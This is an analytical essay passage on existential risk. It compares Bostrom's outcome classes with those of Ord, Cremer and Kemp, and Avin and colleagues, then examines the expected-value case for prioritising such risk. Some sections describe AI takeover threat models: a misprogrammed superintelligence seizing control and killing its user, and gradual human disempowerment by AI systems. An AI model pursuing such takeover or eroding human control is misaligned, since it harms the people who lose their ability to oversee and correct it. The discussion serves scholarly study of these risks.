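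In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until little or nothing we value remains. One route is a race to colonise space, in which lineages that spend all their resources on sending out more probes would outcompete lineages that spend some on living well. Such a race could take a very long time, but Bostrom thought it might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so decisions made fairly soon could determine the outcome.

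### The classes of 2013

In 2013, Bostrom replaced the concept of posthumanity with technological maturity, defined as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build conscious artificial minds. The new classes depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity and in what condition.

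| Class | Subclass | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | None | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Unrecovered collapse | Humanity loses much of its present capability and never regains it | Nobody rebuilds after a global nuclear war |
| | Plateauing | Progress levels off far below maturity | A stable world regime blocks new technology |
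| | Recurrent collapse | Civilisation collapses and recovers in an endless cycle | The same kind of disaster strikes each time people rebuild |
| Flawed realisation | Unconsummated realisation | Humanity develops mature technology but gets little value from it | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| | Ephemeral realisation | A good beginning is bound to decay | Humanity splits into competing factions that can never reunite |
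| Subsequent ruination | None | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them | Hostile aliens conquer a spacefaring civilisation |

Recurrent collapse has no counterpart among the 2002 scenarios, and Bostrom found it hard to make plausible. Its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilisation everywhere, too weak to kill everybody, and reliable enough to return each time, even though later civilisations could learn from earlier ones. The longer the cycle has to last, the less likely it becomes. If each rebuilt civilisation had a 10 per cent chance of leaving the cycle, either by reaching technological maturity or by going extinct, the chance of still being in it would be 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, after 20 rounds and about half a per cent after 50.

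Bostrom included subsequent ruination for completeness but set it aside in practice. People today can influence events after technological maturity only by helping humanity reach it in good condition, which already means avoiding the other three classes. He also thought the risk would probably be low by then. A disaster on one planet couldn't kill a civilisation spread over many, few dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and a mature civilisation would have much better foresight than ours. The class still matters for calculations, since the value of getting through this century depends partly on how likely later ruin is.

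If humanity realises a good part of its potential before usable energy runs out, Bostrom counts that as a success, and it belongs in none of the classes.

### Where the old classes do not fit the new ones

Bangs roughly became human extinction, crunches became permanent stagnation, and shrieks became flawed realisation. Several cases don't follow this pattern.

Bostrom's 2002 scheme has no class for a slow extinction, such as human fertility declining over several centuries until nobody is left. This isn't a bang, because bangs are sudden, or a crunch, because human life continues in a crunch. Shrieks and whimpers both require posthumanity. Bostrom did mention a gradual loss of fertility in 2002, but he left it out of his list of bangs, saying it seemed too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster, although his definition of a bang already excluded it. His 2013 classification counts it as human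 extinction, which can happen at any speed.

Whimpers fall into two of the new classes. A whimper is an ephemeral realisation if the way humanity reached maturity made the later decline unavoidable, as with a colonisation race that nobody can stop. It is a subsequent ruination if the civilisation had good prospects and then met hostile aliens with better technology. Bostrom had already treated these two cases differently in 2002, when he called evolutionary decline a weighty concern for long-term strategy and said we could safely leave the threat of hostile aliens to future generations.

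But many declines would be avoidable, and not purely a matter of luck. Suppose a civilisation reaches maturity with institutions that give it a 50 per cent chance of later tearing itself apart, when better institutions would have cut the chance to 10 per cent. People who shaped the institutions early could have removed 40 percentage points of the risk, even though the collapse could be classed as subsequent ruination. Bostrom's reason for setting subsequent ruination aside only covers the part of the risk that doesn't depend on how the civilisation reaches maturity.

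A badly programmed superintelligence appears twice in Bostrom's 2002 lists. Under "bangs", he imagined one that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. Under "shrieks", it takes over and pursues its faulty goals. The machine is intelligent and comes from Earth, so on a literal reading Earth-originating intelligent life survives in both cases. Since Bostrom's "humanity" includes non-biological successors, a takeover of this kind fits better under flawed realisation, even if every human being dies.

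Replacing posthumanity with technological maturity also changes how some outcomes are classified. Posthumanity depends on what kind of beings exist, while technological maturity depends on what a civilisation can do. If people developed the best feasible technology but chose to keep their present bodies and lifespans permanently, they would reach maturity without becoming posthuman. This outcome looks like a crunch under the 2002 classification. Under the 2013 classification, it isn't stagnation, and whether it counts as flawed depends on how good their lives are and how many people get to live them. A society of enhanced people who stopped developing technology well short of the maximum would be posthuman but stagnant.

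The extinction and stagnation classes can also overlap. Bostrom defines the extinction class as extinction before technological maturity, and permanent stagnation would normally end that way, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years and a civilisation stuck at a low level of technology probably couldn't leave. One can separate the two classes by asking which event ruled out the better futures, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord did for the dictatorship that a supervolcano eventually destroyed.

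### Which classes need a value judgement

Someone who knew all the facts could identify human extinction and permanent stagnation without judging what is good, by checking whether humanity survived and what its technology could do. Identifying flawed realisation requires a value judgement, because Bostrom requires the flaw to be dismal, meaning that humanity realises only a small part of the value it could have had. The flaw must also be irremediable, meaning that nobody could feasibly correct it later. Identifying subsequent ruination requires a value judgement too, because it involves deciding that humanity's prospects were good and that later events ruined them.

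The 2002 classes were less cleanly divided. Bostrom included "desirable" in the definition of shrieks and "the things we value" in that of whimpers, and even bangs depended on his assumption that existence is not worse than non-existence. The 2013 extinction class needs no such assumption, so people who think extinction would be a mercy and people who think it would be the worst possible outcome can agree on whether it has happened and how likely it is. But classifying an outcome as extinction is then not in itself a reason to prevent it, so Bostrom has to supply that reason separately.

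Whether an outcome counts as a shriek can depend heavily on one's values, as Bostrom's 2002 remark about delay shows. If a desirable future has to include the people now alive, a long delay is a shriek. Someone who doesn't care which generation enjoys the future would see merely a late success. Under the 2013 scheme, the same delayed future reaches maturity and isn't flawed for the people who live in it, so one could call it a flawed realisation only by judging it from the standpoint of those who didn't live to see it.

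### A halted world and a world of unconscious machines

A stable world government that halts technology is easy to classify. Bostrom originally listed it as a crunch, giving the example of a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Under his 2013 classification, it is a case of plateauing. If the government fell after ten thousand years and humanity's prospects were still intact, it would only have caused a long delay.

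Timing can change how an otherwise similar government is classified. A small group might control the first superintelligence, use it to take over the world, and then allow only a few of the good things that mature technology makes possible. Bostrom called this a shriek, and in his later scheme it is unconsummated realisation. Daily life could be much the same under a government that blocks technology before it matures. But calling that government a catastrophe only requires showing that it will block technology forever, while calling the small group's rule a catastrophe also requires showing that the group's values are bad enough to waste most of the future.

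Bostrom's 2013 example of unconsummated realisation is a future in which machines without consciousness could run a vast and productive economy, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. Greaves would call this extinction, because her definition requires sentient life to survive. Her classification is simpler, but under either one an observer would have to know whether the machines were conscious, and couldn't tell from what they had built. To judge the outcome an existential catastrophe, the observer would also have to believe that a future without experience has little or no value. Someone who thinks that knowledge or beauty is valuable even if nobody experiences it might disagree.

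The classification also depends on the machines' history, even when the final state is identical. If engineers built them without consciousness from the start, the mature civilisation never had much value. If conscious minds first built a flourishing civilisation and competition then replaced them with cheaper unconscious machines, a period of great value came before the decline. This second case would be a whimper in the older classification and probably ephemeral realisation in the newer one.

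### Human influence lost gradually to AI systems

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process than the sudden takeover in many AI catastrophe scenarios, one that needs no takeover and no plan by any AI system. They observe that economies, cultures and states currently serve people reasonably well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers also has to keep them at least somewhat content.

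If AI systems become cheaper and better at nearly all of this work, firms that insist on human control will lose to firms that don't, and states will face similar pressure from their rivals. A government funded by taxes on AI profits then has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil states can neglect theirs. Citizens might ask the state to share the wealth, but they would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues also think that AI surveillance and automated police could make protest ineffective. This matters to the argument because the loss of influence is existential only if people can't reverse it. Their case rests on mechanisms and historical analogies, so it shows how this could happen but gives little guidance on how probable it is.

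Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks. For example, if the economy grows a thousandfold and people keep 1 per cent of it, they are ten times richer, but AI systems use the other 99 per cent for purposes that mean nothing to people. They call this an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls. A totalist would agree if the 99 per cent produced no wellbeing. A donor with a person-affecting view might find no catastrophe, because people became ten times richer. In the absolute form, people can no longer afford land, energy or food and may die out, which is a disaster on almost any view.

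In Bostrom's 2013 scheme, both forms fit most naturally under flawed realisation, even if every human died, because the AI systems would carry on as Earth-originating intelligent life. This classification holds only if the AI systems' technology eventually reaches maturity. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption those scenarios share. If progress stopped well short of maturity while people remained powerless, the outcome would count as permanent stagnation.

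The AI systems might also have good lives of their own. Bostrom's framework could then count the outcome as a success for "humanity", even though human beings had lost all control over it. Kulveit and colleagues judge a society by whether it satisfies what humans want, so they would still count the outcome as a loss. This disagreement is about whose future matters, and Bostrom's broad use of "humanity" makes it easy to miss.

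Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different gradual route, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. To illustrate the accumulative hypothesis, she imagines a 2040 in which AI-made misinformation makes public debate almost impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, surveillance is pervasive, and nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs have been lost. Society could survive each of these alone, but together they leave it too weak to absorb a further shock.

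Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in unrecovered collapse or extinction, while the civilisation that Kulveit and colleagues describe may keep growing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under the heading of gradual or accumulative loss of control. This grouping suits the study of causes, because both scenarios involve many AI systems spread throughout society. The endings matter more to someone deciding what to fund, because stores of food and spare parts would help people through a collapse but would do little for people who are already well fed and can no longer influence their government.

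Kasirzadeh contrasts her hypothesis with a conventional view that she attributes to Bostrom and Ord, quoting Ord as saying he means catastrophe in the sense of "a single decisive event". Her description fits Bostrom's best-known AI scenarios, in which one machine rapidly outgrows human control, but not his classifications. Whimpers are gradual by definition, and none of the 2013 classes depends on how quickly the harm occurs. In a slow decline, most of the loss may come well before the event that people would remember.

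### A civilisation that chooses to stay where it is

A world that stays at today's level of technology until the Earth becomes uninhabitable counts as permanent stagnation in Bostrom's 2013 scheme. It does so even if everyone in it is healthy, free and reasonably happy, and even if they chose together to keep technology where it is.

Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom built a particular moral outlook into his definition of existential risk by equating a desirable future with technological maturity. Under his scheme, a nuclear war that soon kills everyone and a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress are both existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it absurd to treat the two as morally equivalent. They credit Bostrom with being open about his outlook, since readers can more easily reject values that an author has stated.

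Part of this goes too far, because Bostrom wouldn't need a class for flawed realisation if he thought maturity was enough for a good future. Two outcomes can also belong to the same category without being equally bad. But he did write that the other classes are of comparable seriousness to extinction, and a totalist will find that conclusion hard to avoid. Ten billion people living for a hundred years each, generation after generation for a billion years, make 10^17 lives. That is so few compared with the largest futures totalists consider that the contented civilisation and the nuclear war both end up near the bottom of the scale. Someone who doesn't measure the future by its total wellbeing can reasonably reply that 10^17 good lives are a great success.

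Bostrom's best reply starts from moral uncertainty. We may be badly confused about what is valuable, and we may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. He therefore sees great option value in becoming wiser and more capable before deciding what to do with the universe. Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later with better information. He wants humanity to gain better judgement, coordination and technology without corrupting its values. If humanity permanently lost the ability to advance, it would have to live simply, which a mature civilisation could still choose to do.

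This is a good argument for keeping the ability to reach technological maturity, but a weaker one for calling it a catastrophe when people who have that ability decide not to use it. Suppose each generation of the contented civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of resuming development and a 0.1 per cent chance of going extinct. The probability that it resumes development before going extinct is then about 0.01 / 0.011, or 91 per cent. The remaining 9 per cent risk of extinction is serious, but until extinction happens the civilisation can still reach maturity. Defining stagnation as permanently losing the opportunity for maturity, rather than as never reaching it, would fit Bostrom's argument better and answer much of the objection.

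The objection would still apply to a civilisation that made its choice irreversible, for example by permanently banning the relevant research. In that case, moral uncertainty does favour keeping the option open, if doing so is safe enough. For example, a donor might be 90 per cent confident in a view on which contented life at today's level is as good as any future, and 10 per cent confident in totalism. If extinction scores 0 and the best future scores 100 on each view, a ban scores about 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Keeping the option open, with an even chance that later generations use it well, scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. If keeping it open also adds a risk of extinction from dangerous technology, the 95 falls in proportion to that risk, and the ban scores higher once the added risk is a little over 5 per cent.

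The result also depends on giving both views the same scale. Cremer and Kemp warn that common ways of combining moral theories tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh the others when future populations are large. If the donor measured totalism's stakes in numbers of lives, her 10 per cent could override everything else she believes. Cremer and Kemp also raise a related problem for Ord that applies to Bostrom. Nobody wants to preserve the option of creating vast numbers of miserable minds, for example, so one must decide which options are worth keeping before using option value to guide policy.

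Bostrom also compared humanity to a rocket in flight. A rocket can rest on the launch pad or coast in space, but it can't stay in mid-air for long, and using less fuel to hover longer may only waste its chance of reaching safety. He concluded that people who care about sustainability should look for a path that avoids disaster, even if no point along the way could last. The analogy works if today's level of technology is like mid-air, too dangerous for anyone to stay there for a billion years. Cremer and Kemp assume that their contented civilisation has found a way to stay. Bostrom may doubt that this is realistic, but that doubt is about risk and doesn't show that such a life would be a catastrophe if people managed it.

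### Classifying by outcome and by mechanism

In *The Precipice*, Ord classifies existential catastrophes as extinction, unrecovered collapse or permanent dystopia, without using technological maturity as a dividing line. A civilisation that dies out after settling the galaxy therefore goes in the same class as one that dies out tomorrow. A contented civilisation that remains at today's level of technology fits none of the classes unless someone argues that it is a dystopia. Ord allows for dystopias that their inhabitants want, so someone could argue this, but they would have to do so explicitly because it doesn't follow from his definitions.

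This makes Ord's classes more neutral than Bostrom's, though not completely. According to Cremer and Kemp, Ord uses "collapse" to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture, and he doesn't explain why agriculture, cities or states would make humanity more likely to fulfil its potential. People who care most about virtue, freedom or equality might not regret losing industry. They might still regret a world of foragers who could do nothing about an approaching asteroid, but their concern would then be extinction, which is a separate class.

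Both authors classify risks by outcome, which helps in judging how much is at stake. Deciding what to fund also requires knowing how disasters happen. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each scenario by the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the human failure to prevent or contain it. In an asteroid strike, for example, nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the food system fails because crops don't get enough sunlight.

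Asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war begin very differently, but all three could block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Avin and colleagues suggest planning for them together, for instance by developing foods that don't depend on photosynthesis. A donor who looked only at outcomes could easily miss this opportunity, because each of the three might end in extinction, unrecovered collapse or full recovery. Human failures deserve the same attention. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident, before which the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

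Avin and colleagues' scheme covers global catastrophic risks, so it can include scenarios from which humanity would certainly recover. It also leaves out some of Bostrom's cases, because they define a critical system by its importance for humanity's ability to survive in its current form. For example, a permanent world government that kept everybody fed and healthy could block all further technology without damaging any such system.

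## The argument for giving existential risk priority

A donor can use Bostrom's classes to identify the outcomes that would destroy most of the future's value. She still needs a reason to spend money on preventing them rather than on protecting people from malaria or a recession. Bostrom's reason builds on a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### Parfit's comparison

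Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit then asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, or the one between that war and the war that kills everyone. He thought most people would choose the first, but he believed the second was very much greater.

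A war that kills 99% of 8 billion people causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 1% adds 80 million. If one counts only the deaths, most people are right that the first loss is greater. But Parfit pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so the survivors of that war could have nearly all of human history ahead of them. If 10^16 people would have lived in that history, killing the last 80 million also prevents those 10^16 lives, more than a million times the death toll of the war.

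Parfit's conclusion depends on the survivors recovering, because humanity also loses its future in the first war if they never rebuild. Someone who cares mainly about the future should therefore agree with him only if recovery is more likely than not.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the 99 per cent to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater. In the plain version, 213 of 257 British participants gave this ranking. Only 50 of them, or 23 per cent, thought the difference between the catastrophe and extinction was greater.

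Other participants saw one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. In the fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who thought the second step was greater.

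| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect what comes afterwards. The zebra results fit this explanation, and so do the British results for sterilisation, though the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant in the American sample. The utopia result is harder to interpret because that version also told participants that humanity recovers, which the plain version left open. Some of the rise from 23 to 77 per cent may therefore come from people who had doubted recovery. The last column covers only 65 people, recruited through effective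 altruism channels.

### From the comparison to a priority

Parfit compared outcomes that were certain to happen. A donor can only make an outcome slightly more or less likely, so she also needs to know what a small change in probability is worth. Bostrom's 2013 argument addresses this question and can be stated in five premises.

1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the future could contain a vast number of good lives.
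2. The value of those lives adds up, so twice as many equally good lives are worth twice as much.
3. The value of a life does not depend on when someone lives it, or on whether that person exists yet.
4. People today can change the probability of existential catastrophe.
5. An impartial person should rank options by expected value, even when the change in probability is tiny.

If all five are true, a very small reduction in existential risk can be worth more than saving millions of people now. The conclusion that reducing this risk should usually have priority also depends on the assumption that few other actions affect the far future as much.

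### Bostrom's population estimates

For his lowest estimate of the number of future lives, Bostrom assumed that the Earth will support at least a billion people at a time for a billion years. That makes 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of 100 years each. The estimate leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

His second estimate adds other planets. He considered the part of the universe that an expanding civilisation could eventually reach, which has a radius of about 15 billion light years. Based on his figures for the density of matter and starlight, it contains roughly 3 × 10^19 stars like the Sun. If one star in a thousand has a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years, there are 3 × 10^16 such planets with 10^18 years of life on each. The total is 3 × 10^34 years of life, which Bostrom rounded down to 10^34.

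For the third estimate, he assumed that most future minds will run on computers. He used a futurist's estimate that a civilisation could draw enough power from one star for 10^42 operations per second, and assumed that emulating a human brain takes 10^17. Each star could then run 10^25 minds at once. Multiplying by 3 × 10^19 stars and an average of 5 billion remaining years gives about 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives of 100 years. (Bostrom also expressed this total as 10^71 operations. On his assumptions it should be nearer 10^78, because a year has about 30 million seconds.)

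Bostrom then multiplied these populations by small changes in risk. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point lowers the probability by 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8. With 10^16 lives at stake, that reduction is worth 10^8 lives, which agrees with Bostrom's figure of at least a hundred times the value of a million lives.

Bostrom's calculation for the largest estimate understates the result by a factor of ten billion. He gave the figure of 10^52 lives only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and considered a reduction in risk of "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", which is 10^-20. The product is 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives, but Bostrom printed a hundred billion times a billion, which is 10^20. Correcting the mistake strengthens his conclusion. The mistake also suggests that intuition helps little with numbers this large, since 10^20 and 10^30 lives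 both just seem enormous.

All three estimates give the number of people who could live, but an expected value calculation requires the expected number. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the Earth will support a billion people for a billion years, and humanity otherwise dies out fairly soon, the expected number is about 10^14 and Bostrom's small reduction is worth a million lives. The size of this correction depends on the risks humanity will face later.

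### Does the value of lives add up?

Totalists accept the second premise by definition. Parfit also made the best-known argument against their view. If value simply adds up across lives, then for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, because he expects future lives to be better than today's. Suppose an excellent life has a wellbeing of 100, and each life adds its wellbeing minus 20 to the value of the world. Lives barely worth living then make the world worse, so the Repugnant Conclusion no longer follows. But 10^16 excellent lives still have 80 per cent of the value a totalist would give them.

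The argument is much weaker if what matters is average wellbeing. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If their wellbeing averaged 50 and the next 10^16 people would average 60, the average over all of history would rise to almost exactly 60. It would still rise to 59.9 with a thousandth as many future people. Someone who cares about the average may want humanity to survive so that better future lives raise it, but the huge population estimates are almost irrelevant to her.

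Another view is that more good lives are always better, but each adds less value than the last, and their total value approaches a limit. This alternative matters most for the donor because it could also keep the choice from depending entirely on tiny probabilities.

### People who do not exist yet

On a person-affecting view, the reason to prevent extinction is to save the people alive today, not to bring about the 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk by 10^-8 saves 8 × 10^9 × 10^-8 = 80 lives in expectation on this view, compared with 100 million on the totalist calculation.

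Many people are unsure about this premise. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). The average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint. Higher answers were weakly correlated with thinking extinction bad.

The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that neutrality about adding new people is harder to defend than it seems. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a wellbeing of 60, or the same child with a wellbeing of 80. If adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, one might say that having the child at either level is exactly as good as having no child. It would follow that having the child at 60 is as good as having the child at 80, but having the child at 80 is plainly better.

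One can avoid the contradiction by saying that having a child and not having one are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and the two are not equally good. Broome objects that a policy that harms people alive today while adding many happy people may then also be incomparable with doing nothing. In that case the harm would no longer count decisively against the policy, even though adding people was supposed to be neutral.

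Most people also think it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable. If one future life in a thousand is miserable, a future of 10^16 people contains 10^13 miserable lives. If creating happy lives is neutral, the happy lives do nothing to offset the miserable ones, and painless extinction would prevent a great deal of harm. Many people who start out sympathetic to the person-affecting view take this alarming result as a reason to give happy lives some positive weight.

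A suffering-focused view gives happiness some weight but suffering much more. Suppose 1 per cent of future lives are miserable and the rest are good, with each good life worth one unit of value. If a miserable life outweighs 50 good ones, every hundred people add 99 − 50 = 49 units, and survival is worth a lot. If it outweighs 100, every hundred people add 99 − 100 = −1, and a larger population makes the future worse. Population size affects how large the total is but not whether it is positive or negative, so a donor can't use it to judge whether the future is worth saving.

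Bostrom's framework partly accommodates this view, because a future full of suffering can count as a flawed realisation. The donor could work on preventing such futures and leave extinction to others. She would still be using Bostrom's reasoning, since slightly reducing the chance of enormous suffering would have a very high expected value for her. But she would disagree with a totalist about what to fund.

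### Discounting later lives

Many economists give less weight to benefits the later they come. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, used the best-known low rate, discounting future wellbeing by 0.1 per cent a year. Even this rate greatly reduces Bostrom's lowest estimate. A constant benefit that lasts a billion years counts for only about 1,000 years' worth, because years in the distant future get almost no weight.

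| Annual discount rate | Weight of a billion-year future, in years | Value in lives | Value of cutting risk by 10^-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 billion | 10^16 | 100 million lives |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 10^10 | 100 lives |
| 3% | about 34 | 3.4 × 10^8 | about 3 lives |

The figures use Bostrom's population of one billion. At Stern's discount rate, the value of the risk reduction is within a factor of ten of what a donor with a person-affecting view would calculate.

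However, the Stern Review's rate of 0.1 per cent represented the annual chance that humanity would not be there to benefit, not a judgement that later people matter less. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) of surviving a century. Bostrom has to allow for the same risk when he estimates the expected number of future lives, and discounting those lives for it again would count it twice. The 1,000 years are then a forecast of how long humanity will last if the annual risk never changes, but the donor is trying to lower that risk.

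Economists also discount future money because they expect later generations to be richer and so to benefit less from an extra pound. This makes sense when deciding how much to invest in a bridge, but it isn't a reason to think that a rich person's death matters less.

The remaining reason to discount future wellbeing is pure time preference, which gives wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, one death today counts for as much as a billion deaths about 700 years from now. Few people would defend that comparison directly. A donor may reasonably feel special obligations to her own children and grandchildren, but Bostrom addresses his argument to someone choosing impartially.

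### Infinite values

Adding up lives also fails if the total is infinite. Suppose the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many good lives, most of them too far away for us to affect. The total is then infinite whether we save 10^16 people or kill them. Every option has the same infinite expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to prevent anything.

The simplest solution is to compare only the differences that actions make. Saving 10^16 people is then better than saving one, however many people live beyond our reach. This works as long as nobody can make an infinite difference, which is hard to be certain of.

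*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a case called Dyson's Wager. You can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research could allow infinitely many blissful lives. A 1 in 10^100 chance of an infinite gain has infinite expected value, so the research would have the higher expected value even if the charity could save a billion people.

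A donor who reasons this way could still decide to fund work on preventing extinction, because humanity has to survive to do anything of infinite value. But the number of people who could live on Earth or in other galaxies would not affect her decision. She would also have to abandon every other project for any that offered a slightly better chance of infinite value.

### Raising the risk by mistake

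The fourth premise is easy to accept in general. For instance, finding a dangerous asteroid early enough to deflect it would lower the risk of extinction. It is harder to know whether a particular project raises or lowers the risk. Research on dangerous viruses can lead to vaccines, but it can also show somebody how to make a weapon.

Suppose a grant has a 51 per cent chance of lowering existential risk by 10^-8 and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 2 per cent of 10^-8, or 2 × 10^-10, which is worth 2 million lives on Bostrom's lowest estimate. If the two chances are reversed, the expected loss is 2 million lives. When the stakes are large, the size of the donor's effect matters much less, and whether she is right about its direction matters much more. If she has no idea whether the grant is more likely to lower or raise the risk, the size of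 the future gives her no reason to pay for it.

### Do people rank priorities by expected value?

The fifth premise is controversial even among people who accept the others. Most members of the public don't seem to set their priorities this way, according to *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). In one American sample, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent, but the same people thought the chance would have to be 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. In another sample, participants ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight goals, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

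In a further experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value and told them to use it in their answers. The training had no effect on how much they prioritised extinction over other problems, but it lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent.

A person can accept expected value and still rank extinction sixth, if they think it is fairly likely but that more spending would hardly reduce the risk. The answers also depended on the question. When the researchers asked an American sample about extinction by itself, 63 per cent agreed that preventing it should be the very highest priority.

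### Pascal's mugging

A more serious objection to the fifth premise is that it leads to fanaticism, which means preferring even a tiny chance of a vast enough good to any modest good that is certain. One of the best-known illustrations is Bostrom's own *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal values happy days without limit, and he considers 2,000 of them twice as good as 1,000. He is also indifferent to risk and delay.

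Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises an extra 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 happy days, against a loss of one, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

Pascal might have replied that bigger promises are less credible. Earlier in the dialogue, he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents, and a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times the contents. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger doesn't object to this. If the chance always falls at least as fast as the promise grows, no promise is big enough to be worth the wallet.

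This reply works for ordinary money, because 20,000 livres are harder to find than 100. It is less convincing for magic, because someone who could create any number of happy days could presumably create 10^20 as easily as 10^18. It is therefore not obvious why Pascal's credence should keep falling in proportion to the promised reward. He could also answer that some other stranger might reward him just as richly for refusing. Since nothing makes one possibility more likely than the other, they cancel out. A donor can't dismiss vaccine stockpiles this way, because there is evidence that vaccines prevent deaths and no comparable evidence that stockpiling them causes pandemics.

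### The devil's tickets

Pascal's mugging makes maximising expected value look foolish, but the alternatives also have strange results. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then to swap that for a hundred years with a probability of 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent.

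Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket that gives you a less than 1 in 10^21 chance of 10^50,000 happy years, so you will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory favours giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. A timid theory lets you refuse some trade that very slightly lowers the probability of winning, however much larger the prize becomes. A third kind of theory denies transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. You could then prefer every ticket to the one before and still prefer the first to the last, so the devil could charge you a small fee for each trade, including the one that takes you back to the start.

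Ranking options by expected value is reckless whenever value has no upper limit. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize ranks above a certain alternative if the prize is more than a trillion times as good. For totalists, adding enough good lives can always make an outcome that good, so a totalist who ranks options by expected value is committed to fanaticism.

The natural way to be timid is to put a limit on value. Suppose no number of additional lives can be worth more than a trillion lives are worth today. Cutting the risk of extinction by 10^-8 is then worth at most 10,000 lives. That is still a lot, but it no longer outweighs everything else a donor might do, and a cut of 10^-20 is worth practically nothing. With a similar limit on the value of happy years, you could stop trading with the devil once the value of your ticket came close to the limit.

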